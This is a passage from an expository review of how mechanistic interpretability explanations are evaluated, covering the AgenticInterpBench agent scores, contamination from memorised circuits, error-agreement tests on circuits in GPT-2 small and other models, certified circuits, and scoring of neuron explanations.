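An earlier method used only the first two penalties, and components outside the intended circuit often affected the output of networks trained with it. Gupta and colleagues used all three penalties to train their 16 main networks until each one passed every swap on the validation data. For the fraction task, the weights they examined had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained network.

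The full collection has 86 networks. Researchers used it to distinguish two circuit-search methods that had looked about equally good when graded against hand-made circuits. Components outside the circuits used as answers had no effect when the researchers replaced their activity with averages, but some did when they replaced it with zeros. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

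### From known circuits to written answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, added written answers to 84 of these circuits, which have 163 components in total. They call the result AgenticInterpBench. They traced each component back to its variable in the RASP program, then gave it a role tag and a short note. For the fraction network, the answers are:

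| Component | Variable | Tag | Note, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 0 | is_x | indicator | detects whether the token is "x" |
| Head 1.2 | frac_prevs | aggregator | finds the fraction by attending over previous positions |

The other three tags are router (moves content between positions), mapper (transforms each position separately) and combiner (merges several signals).

Khan and colleagues then tested HyVE, a system in which a language model acts as the researcher. The model receives a list of the circuit's components and some examples of inputs and outputs, but no description of the task. For each component, it does the following:

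1. **Observe:** write and run code to examine the component's activity.
2. **Hypothesise:** propose what the component does.
3. **Validate:** design an intervention, run it, and accept or reject the hypothesis. After a rejection, it proposes another, up to a limit of three.

The model receives the list of tags only after it has finished with every component. It then chooses the tags, writes the descriptions and infers the task.

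Claude Sonnet 4.6 observed that the fraction network's MLP produced very different outputs for "x" than for other tokens, whose outputs were nearly identical. It proposed that the MLP detects "x". Swapping the MLP's output between an "x" and another token had nearly the full expected effect in both directions, so Claude accepted the hypothesis, which matches the reference answer.

### The scores and how judges gave them

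| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role tags | **0.79** | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Component descriptions | 0.58 | **0.59** | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Task descriptions | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | **0.93** | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

A tag counted as right only if it matched the reference tag exactly. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each compared the component descriptions with the reference notes and scored them 1 for correct, 0.5 for partly correct or 0 for wrong. Khan and colleagues kept the lower score. The same models marked task descriptions right or wrong, and a description counted as right only if both marked it right.

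Two people also marked a subset of the answers without knowing which model had written each one. Their agreement with the automatic marks was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The automatic marks are therefore a reasonably reliable measure of how well an answer agrees with the reference text.

### Right tag, wrong description

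One agent described head 1.2 as combining information from earlier positions into a running fraction, which fits the tag "aggregator". It got half marks because it also said, wrongly, that the head attends preferentially to positions holding "x". On "x a c x", equal attention gives the correct answer of 1/2, but weights of 0.4 on each "x" and 0.1 on each other position would give 0.8.

The averages show that this was common. Claude's mean description score was 0.58, so at most 58% of its descriptions can have earned full marks. It got 79% of the tags right, so at least 21% of components had a correct tag but a description that earned less than full marks. The same calculation for Qwen gives at least 42%. A correct role tag is therefore weak evidence that whoever assigned it understands the component.

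Tags are easier than descriptions to get right by chance, so the gap between the two scores doesn't measure how much the labels conceal about an agent's understanding. In this benchmark, every indicator, mapper and combiner is an MLP, and every aggregator and router is an attention head. Someone who called every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would get 104 of the 163 tags right, or 64%, without running any experiments. Qwen did only slightly better. A description also makes more claims than a tag and can lose marks for any of them, so some of the gap would probably remain even for an agent that understood the circuits well.

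The high scores for task descriptions should also be read with caution. The agent can often infer a task from the examples, and it is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. When the researchers removed the validation stage, Gemini's task score fell from 0.83 to 0.69, still higher than its score for component descriptions.

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model. It did worse than HyVE on tags and component descriptions. It matched HyVE's task score even though it gathered less evidence, running a causal intervention in only 15 cases and never loading the network in four.

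### Where the agents failed

The stronger models rarely had trouble forming a hypothesis. One of the researchers checked 17 components and found that Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 each based 16 of 17 hypotheses fully on their observations. Qwen did so for only seven and often added unsupported details.

Testing was harder. Human raters scored the validation plans from 0 to 2, and GPT-5.4 came first with 1.71, compared with 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. However, nearly half of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code failed. Common errors across the models included mismatched array sizes and misused software functions. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans were weaker tests. (The raters agreed only moderately about what makes a plan good, so small differences in these scores mean little.)

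One plan for head 1.2 was to replace its output with an average and check whether this disrupted the running fraction. This would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to all positions or mostly to "x", so the mistake in the description could go undetected. Validation helped only modestly overall. Removing it lowered the description score from 0.58 to 0.51 for Claude and from 0.59 to 0.53 for Gemini, and barely changed it for the other two.

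### Three-number addition in Llama-3-8B

To see whether HyVE works on an ordinary language model, the researchers used a circuit in Llama-3-8B for problems of the form A + B + C, which one of them had helped to find in earlier work. They selected ten components, some of which look important but aren't needed for the answer. No program specifies what these components do, so Khan and colleagues wrote the reference answers themselves after running interventions on 99 problems. Three people then rated the agents' descriptions:

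| Agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Validation helped Claude revise its explanation of head 16.1, which attends mostly to C. Claude first proposed that the head was a main route for C, but removing it had no effect, so Claude proposed instead that it was a backup. Two other heads also carry C to the end of the prompt. With both of those removed, the model got 41% of the problems right, and removing head 16.1 as well reduced this to 12%.

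Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, did worst here. It often assumed that a component caused the answer because its output pointed towards the answer. For example, the output of the MLP in layer 31 strongly favours the right number, but removing that MLP lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99%. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal shows that success on InterpBench networks may not carry over.

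### Recalling an answer instead of deriving it

Another problem with grading on famous circuits is that the agent's model may have been trained on the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines this using six published circuit analyses and an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. When asked directly, Claude listed many of the heads in GPT-2 small's name circuit, with their published roles, without running any experiments. GPT-5, which graded the agent, can also recite parts of that circuit.

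This was hard to notice from the agent's work because Claude never mentioned recognising the task while analysing it, mostly avoided the original terms, and still got some roles wrong. Claude can also guess well without remembering. It denied knowing the published circuit for a task about which object is in which box, then outlined an algorithm much like the published one.

To find out whether the agent used its experiments at all, the researchers corrupted the results it received for the name circuit:

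result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If the agent were only reciting from memory, its accuracy should not depend on α. Accuracy fell substantially when α was above 0.7, so memory alone can't explain the performance. Below that, accuracy hardly changed, which could mean that the agent relied on memory or that it found the real pattern despite the noise. The second is plausible even at α = 0.7. The shuffled values would outweigh the real ones in any one result, but a real pattern would recur across prompts while shuffled ones might not.

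Published answers can also be wrong. One analysis labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but the agent found that on 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for disagreeing with the experts.

The researchers therefore also tried a test that needs no reference text. If two heads have the same role, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. By this measure, the experts' groups of heads were more coherent than random groups in all five circuits. The test can show that heads belong together, but not whether the description of their shared role is correct.

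Khan and colleagues left the name circuit out of their benchmark to reduce the risk of recall. Informed guessing is still possible because the circuits have fewer than two components on average. A reader who is given the examples for the fraction task, and told that the circuit is one MLP followed by one attention head, could guess both roles.

### Small circuits and short notes

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". The InterpBench networks have more natural weights, but each still performs a single task, while a head in a language model may do several jobs. RASP programs also give definite answers, whereas many parts of a language model only make some tokens more or less likely.

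The known answer is also incomplete. Gupta and colleagues train whole heads and MLPs to match the program's variables, which constrains what each component outputs more than how it computes that output.

The judges also only compared each agent's description with a reference note. Nobody used a description to predict the network's output on a new input. Even the reference note for head 1.2 would be a poor guide for that, because it describes the head as attending over "previous positions" without specifying whether these include the current one. On "x a", the fraction at the second position is 1/2 if they do and 1 if they don't. The program uses "<=", which includes the current position, but a description could earn full marks without specifying this.

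## Predicting held-out inputs, unusual inputs and the model's errors

A description can be tested by using it to predict what the network will do on held-out inputs, then running the network to check. Unlike comparison with a reference note, this works even if no one already knows the answer. Researchers have tested circuits, simplified networks and written explanations of neurons this way. The predictions are mostly good when the inputs are ordinary and the network gets them right, and often poor otherwise.

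### How the test works

1. Freeze the account, including any detail that two readers might fill in differently.
2. Choose inputs that nobody used to form the account. Some should resemble the original inputs, some should be unusual, and some should be inputs the network gets wrong.
3. Write down the predictions.
4. Run the network and count the matches, with separate counts for its right and wrong answers.
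5. Count the matches of a trivial baseline, such as "the network always gives the correct answer".

Each form of account needs something different to turn it into predictions:

| Form | Who or what predicts | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative | a person or language model that reads it | the reader guesses from general knowledge |
| Role diagram | a reader, or the circuit itself with everything else ablated | a running circuit uses the network's weights and ignores the labels |
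| Program | a computer, if the program is executable | the program solves the task in its own way |
| Causal model | a computer, using the model's functions | the functions always give the right answer |

A narrative's prediction score depends on the reader as well as the text. Barez and colleagues propose a comparison with no explanation. Another useful control is to give the same reader an explanation of something else. Most studies evaluate a role diagram by running the circuit. This tests the choice of components, but a reader who has only the diagram could not make the same predictions.

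### Right answers and wrong answers

GPT-2 small rarely makes a mistake on the name task, so a circuit that always gives the right name will nearly always agree with the model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* therefore scores each circuit separately on the model's right and wrong answers. Correct agreement is the share of right answers that the circuit also gives, and error agreement is the share of wrong answers that it reproduces exactly.

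From 100,000 prompts, the researchers kept all 884 that the model got wrong and a sample of 10,000 that it got right. They compared only the logits of the two names in each prompt. They tested the published circuit and circuits from three automatic search methods, replacing activity outside each circuit with averages:

| Circuit | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
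| Published (26 heads) | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (402 connections) | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG (6,498 connections) | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning (256 to 268 connections) | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

All four circuits reproduced fewer than half of the model's errors, which is worse than choosing between the two names at random. The faithfulness scores don't measure this, because they are based here on the average logit difference. Two of the circuits scored above 1, the full model's score, because they favour the right name more strongly than the model does.

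All three search methods were designed to match the model's output probabilities, with no reward for the correct answer. A preference for components that help with the task therefore doesn't fully explain why the circuits match the model's errors less well. Errors were also rare, making up only 135 of the 13,000 prompts used in the search. This may contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation either. On a set of science questions, the language model Gemma got 38% of the search examples wrong, yet a circuit with 1% of its connections matched 80.3% of Gemma's right answers and only 54.4% of its wrong ones.

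Errors may also be close calls, where the model's top two logits are so similar that a small disturbance can easily reverse the answer. To check this, the researchers paired each error with a correct answer that had a similar difference between the top two logits. In the name task, the published circuit still matched 94.9% of these correct answers and 14.8% of the errors. For EAP-IG, the gap between the two match rates shrank from 57 percentage points to 40, so close calls explain part of that gap.

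On the science questions, matching sometimes removed the gap between right answers and errors. One Llama circuit agreed with 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of errors, but with only 46.7% of the close right answers. For Gemma, on an easier set of questions, gaps of 15 to 21 points remained at three of the circuit sizes tested.

The docstring task is an exception. The model chose the wrong argument name on 35% of prompts, and an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections reproduced 69.4% of these errors and 65.6% of the right answers. Matching an error is harder here because there are 14 names to choose from. The published docstring circuit also had a small gap between the two rates when the researchers used activity from altered prompts instead of averages, but mainly because the share of right answers it reproduced fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

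When the researchers gave errors half the total weight in ACDC's search, average error agreement on the name task rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, that would mean about 245 more matches on errors and about 7,600 fewer on correct answers.

### Adding 63 components to the name circuit

The researchers then asked what the published name circuit was missing. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one attention head at one position in the sentence, and selected 63. They froze the extended circuit and tested it on 26,000 prompts, of which the model got 225 wrong. The overall agreement follows from their figures:

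| Predictor | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model is always right" | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |
| Published circuit | 99.3% | 14.2% | 98.6% |
| Extended circuit | 98.9% | 75.1% | 98.7% |

The trivial rule beats both circuits on overall agreement, and by that measure the extension appears to add almost nothing. Scored separately, the extension reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its right answers. Like the trivial rule, the published three-step account in words gives the correct name on every prompt of this kind, so both agree with the model 99.1% of the time and predict none of its errors.

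Adding more heads doesn't alone explain the improvement. Random extensions with a similar structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the errors. Shifting the published circuit's logits towards the wrong name reproduced only 20% of them, at the same correct agreement as the extended circuit. The drop in correct agreement may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because it was 0.85 points on another 5,200 prompts.

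The study also traced how the additions produce wrong answers. For example, given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the published circuit gives "Sara", while the model and the extended circuit give "Courtney". Some of the added heads carry information about the object, such as "bone". This changes how the S-inhibition heads affect the name movers, which then copy the wrong name.

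To test this, the researchers replaced the information those heads took from the object with information from a version of the same sentence about a "snack". The extended circuit then gave the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the swap while holding the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of these corrections disappeared. Five heads in the first layer have a smaller effect, changing how later heads find the correct name. Restoring that effect alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

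A reader can now predict that the object sometimes causes a mistake, but not which objects do, because the researchers could not identify which property of the object causes it. Predicting a particular error still requires running the extended circuit.

### When both names are repeated

New prompts from the same templates can't reveal whether an account works for other sentences. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote two variants of the name task that the three steps should not be able to solve:

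- **Two Marys:** an opening about John and Mary going to the store, followed by "Mary was happy. John gave a drink to"
- **Three Marys:** the same, with "Mary sat on a bench" added before the last sentence

The three steps give no answer when both names are repeated. For three Marys, Nainani and colleagues instead read the steps as removing the most frequent name, which predicts "John". But GPT-2 small tends to prefer "Mary" with either two or three Marys. They report that it does so about 89% of the time with two. This is the probability corresponding to the average logit difference of 2.12, so it may not be the share of prompts on which the model preferred "Mary". That could explain why the original study found a lower rate on similar sentences.

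The published circuit did *better* than the model on both variants:

| Prompts | Logit difference, model | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | not needed |
| Two Marys | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three Marys | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

Nainani and colleagues traced this result to how researchers run the circuit. In the original sentences only "John" occurs twice, so the published circuit includes the duplicate-token and induction heads only at the second "John". Running the circuit on the new sentences replaces those heads' activity at the later "Mary" with averages. "John" is then the only name whose repetition can affect the answer, so the circuit never predicts it.

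In the two-Mary sentences, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. The circuit's good score therefore comes from the ablation and is weak evidence of how the full model solves these sentences.

Restoring the missing connections from the later mentions of "Mary" (10 connections for two Marys and 20 for three) brought the circuit closer to the model. A new search using path patching found that the model uses the same 26 heads, mostly in the same roles. With these connections added, the role diagram therefore generalized better than the three-step summary.

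Even the revised diagram doesn't fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model does better when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence, and head 2.2 attends more to whichever name comes first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that this head is a key decision point but leave the details to later work. A reader could predict that the model will be less confident when "John" comes first, but couldn't predict when it will choose "John".

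### Circuits that outperform their network

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address a related problem, which is that changing a few of the examples used to find a circuit can produce a different circuit. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the study).
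4. Keep a component only if the evidence shows that the search would select it in more than a share t of such runs.

The researchers prove, with 99.9% confidence, that the selected components would remain selected after any r changes to the examples, where each change adds, removes or replaces one:

r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down

The image experiments used t = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1. Deleting more examples strengthens the guarantee, and p = 0.99 with the same threshold gives r = 59. But the language tasks had only 100 examples each, so with p = 0.99 a search uses one example on average.

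They found a circuit for each of 100 image classes, such as "African crocodile", in the image classifier ResNet-101. They then tested the circuits on ordinary images and on more difficult sets:

| Images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ordinary) | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Unusual settings and poses | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| Chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |

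Anani and colleagues interpret these results as evidence that certified circuits capture the concept and leave out misleading cues. For example, the components that certification removed from the "digital watch" circuit mostly responded to things like hands and wrists.

High accuracy is not evidence that a circuit predicts the network. On the images chosen to fool classifiers, the network is right 7% of the time and the circuits are right 94% of the time. Both can be right on at most 7% of these images and both wrong on at most 6%, so they can agree on at most 13%.

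The accuracy test also gives each circuit only images of its own class, so a trivial baseline that always outputs "African crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. The guarantee is still useful, but it covers which components the search selects, and a stable list of components can leave out what causes the network's errors.

### Simplified networks on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers often simplify part of a network before they interpret it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023), the simplified version has to predict the original on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the second layer's head attends to the most recent opening bracket that is still unmatched. They simplified this head in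 three ways:

- They kept only the few directions in which its keys and queries vary most.
- They grouped similar keys and queries and replaced each with the centre of its group.
- They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token.

With only four directions, the simplified network matched nearly all of the original's predictions on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. Grouping the keys and queries had a similar effect. Someone who relied on either simplification would have underestimated how well the network generalized.

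The version that gave all the attention to one token made the opposite mistake. It matched the original well on unfamiliar patterns but was slightly more accurate on brackets nested more than ten deep, where the original was right about 75% of the time. At those depths, the original sometimes attended most to the correct bracket but gave other tokens enough weight to make its answer wrong. A program that selects a single match would also fail to reproduce these errors, because it leaves out the small attention weights that cause them.

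Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code. Reducing the number of directions in one head at a time changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. They found no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. The gap was larger for tasks that need precise attention, such as closing a bracket or repeating a variable name.

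One head that behaved like an induction head mattered especially for repeated names. Simplifying it reduced agreement on those names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. These comparisons used only characters that the original network predicted correctly, so they don't measure whether the simplified networks reproduce the original's errors.

### Predicting a neuron's activity from a sentence

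For accounts in words, the largest prediction tests concern single neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to explain about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The method has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activity on each token and writes a short explanation.
2. Using the explanation, GPT-4 estimates how active the neuron will be on each token of some passages. This is the simulation.
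3. The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activity.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how a wrong explanation can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten passages, five on which the neuron is most active and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is only about 0.5%, so the test will almost certainly miss the mistake.

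To look for such mistakes, they sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. They had another language model, GPT-3.5, list words that fit each explanation, put them in sentences and checked whether the neuron was active. They also searched a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 check whether these fit the explanation.

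On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the words its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the words that activated the neuron. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. Explanations assigned to random neurons did far worse, so GPT-4's explanations contain real information. But among these 300, explanations with higher simulation scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

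Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their explanations suggest. If some neurons represent the year, then copying their activity from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran these interchange interventions on tasks involving numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, using the neurons whose explanations fitted best. In most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than random ones. Neurons chosen by their measured activity had much more effect, so the tasks could detect neurons that mattered.

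They blame part of the problem on ordinary language. Over 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could mean pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. Another explanation, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether question marks count. They expect better results from using formal languages, such as programming languages, and from explaining groups of neurons together.

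Later work replaced full simulation with tests that require less computation. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes two, detection and fuzzing. In detection, a language model uses an explanation to predict whether a whole passage will activate the feature. In fuzzing, it makes predictions about individual tokens. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and guessing is expected to score 0.5 in detection. The study concludes that choices in the testing pipeline account for most of the variation in scores.

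A trivial baseline exposes an even simpler problem. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, noticed that the benchmark based on OpenAI's neuron explanations always lists the five most active passages first. A rule that ignores the explanation and predicts activity on the first five passages scored 0.227, while GPT-4's published simulations scored 0.160. (Both figures are correlations pooled across neurons, and Chen devised the rule after seeing the data.)

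Chen then cut passages from natural text at random points, so that position no longer predicted a feature's activity. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. A language-based scorer reached 0.331 over 49 features when it had the right explanations, but only 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the features. This drop is good evidence that the scorer was using the explanations, and therefore that written explanations can help predict activity.

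### Why prediction is not enough

An account could pass all these tests without explaining anything. Suppose someone trains a second network to copy GPT-2 small's answers on the name task, including its mistakes. The copy might predict every new answer correctly, but nobody would learn how GPT-2 small chooses a name.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports a similar result on a smaller scale. The researchers took a circuit from Qwen, another language model, and added a fixed correction to its output for each possible answer. On 169 held-out science questions, error agreement rose from 38.5% to 62.8% and correct agreement from 59.3% to 70.3%. The corrections made the circuit better at predicting Qwen but identified no new part of Qwen's mechanism, so the researchers describe reproducing errors as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

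An account is usually also expected to predict what happens when someone changes the network's internal activity. A network trained only to copy GPT-2 small's answers may have nothing that corresponds to that model's S-inhibition heads, in which case it can't be used to predict the effect of swapping their output. The account of the name task does predict such effects, as in the experiment with "snack", although that experiment used the same errors from which the researchers had worked out the mechanism. Repeating it on new errors would test whether the account predicts both the model's errors and the effects of internal changes.

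Testing an analysis on interventions doesn't show whether it predicts the model's errors. The best causal models of Alpaca's price comparisons, for example, predicted the results of most activation swaps but none of Alpaca's mistakes on ordinary prompts.

An account can pass both tests and still explain nothing. An exact copy of GPT-2 small would predict every answer, every error and the result of every intervention, but a reader would have to analyse the copy in the same way as the original. An account therefore also has to be simple enough for someone to use, and each component added to a circuit to capture more errors makes the account harder to use.
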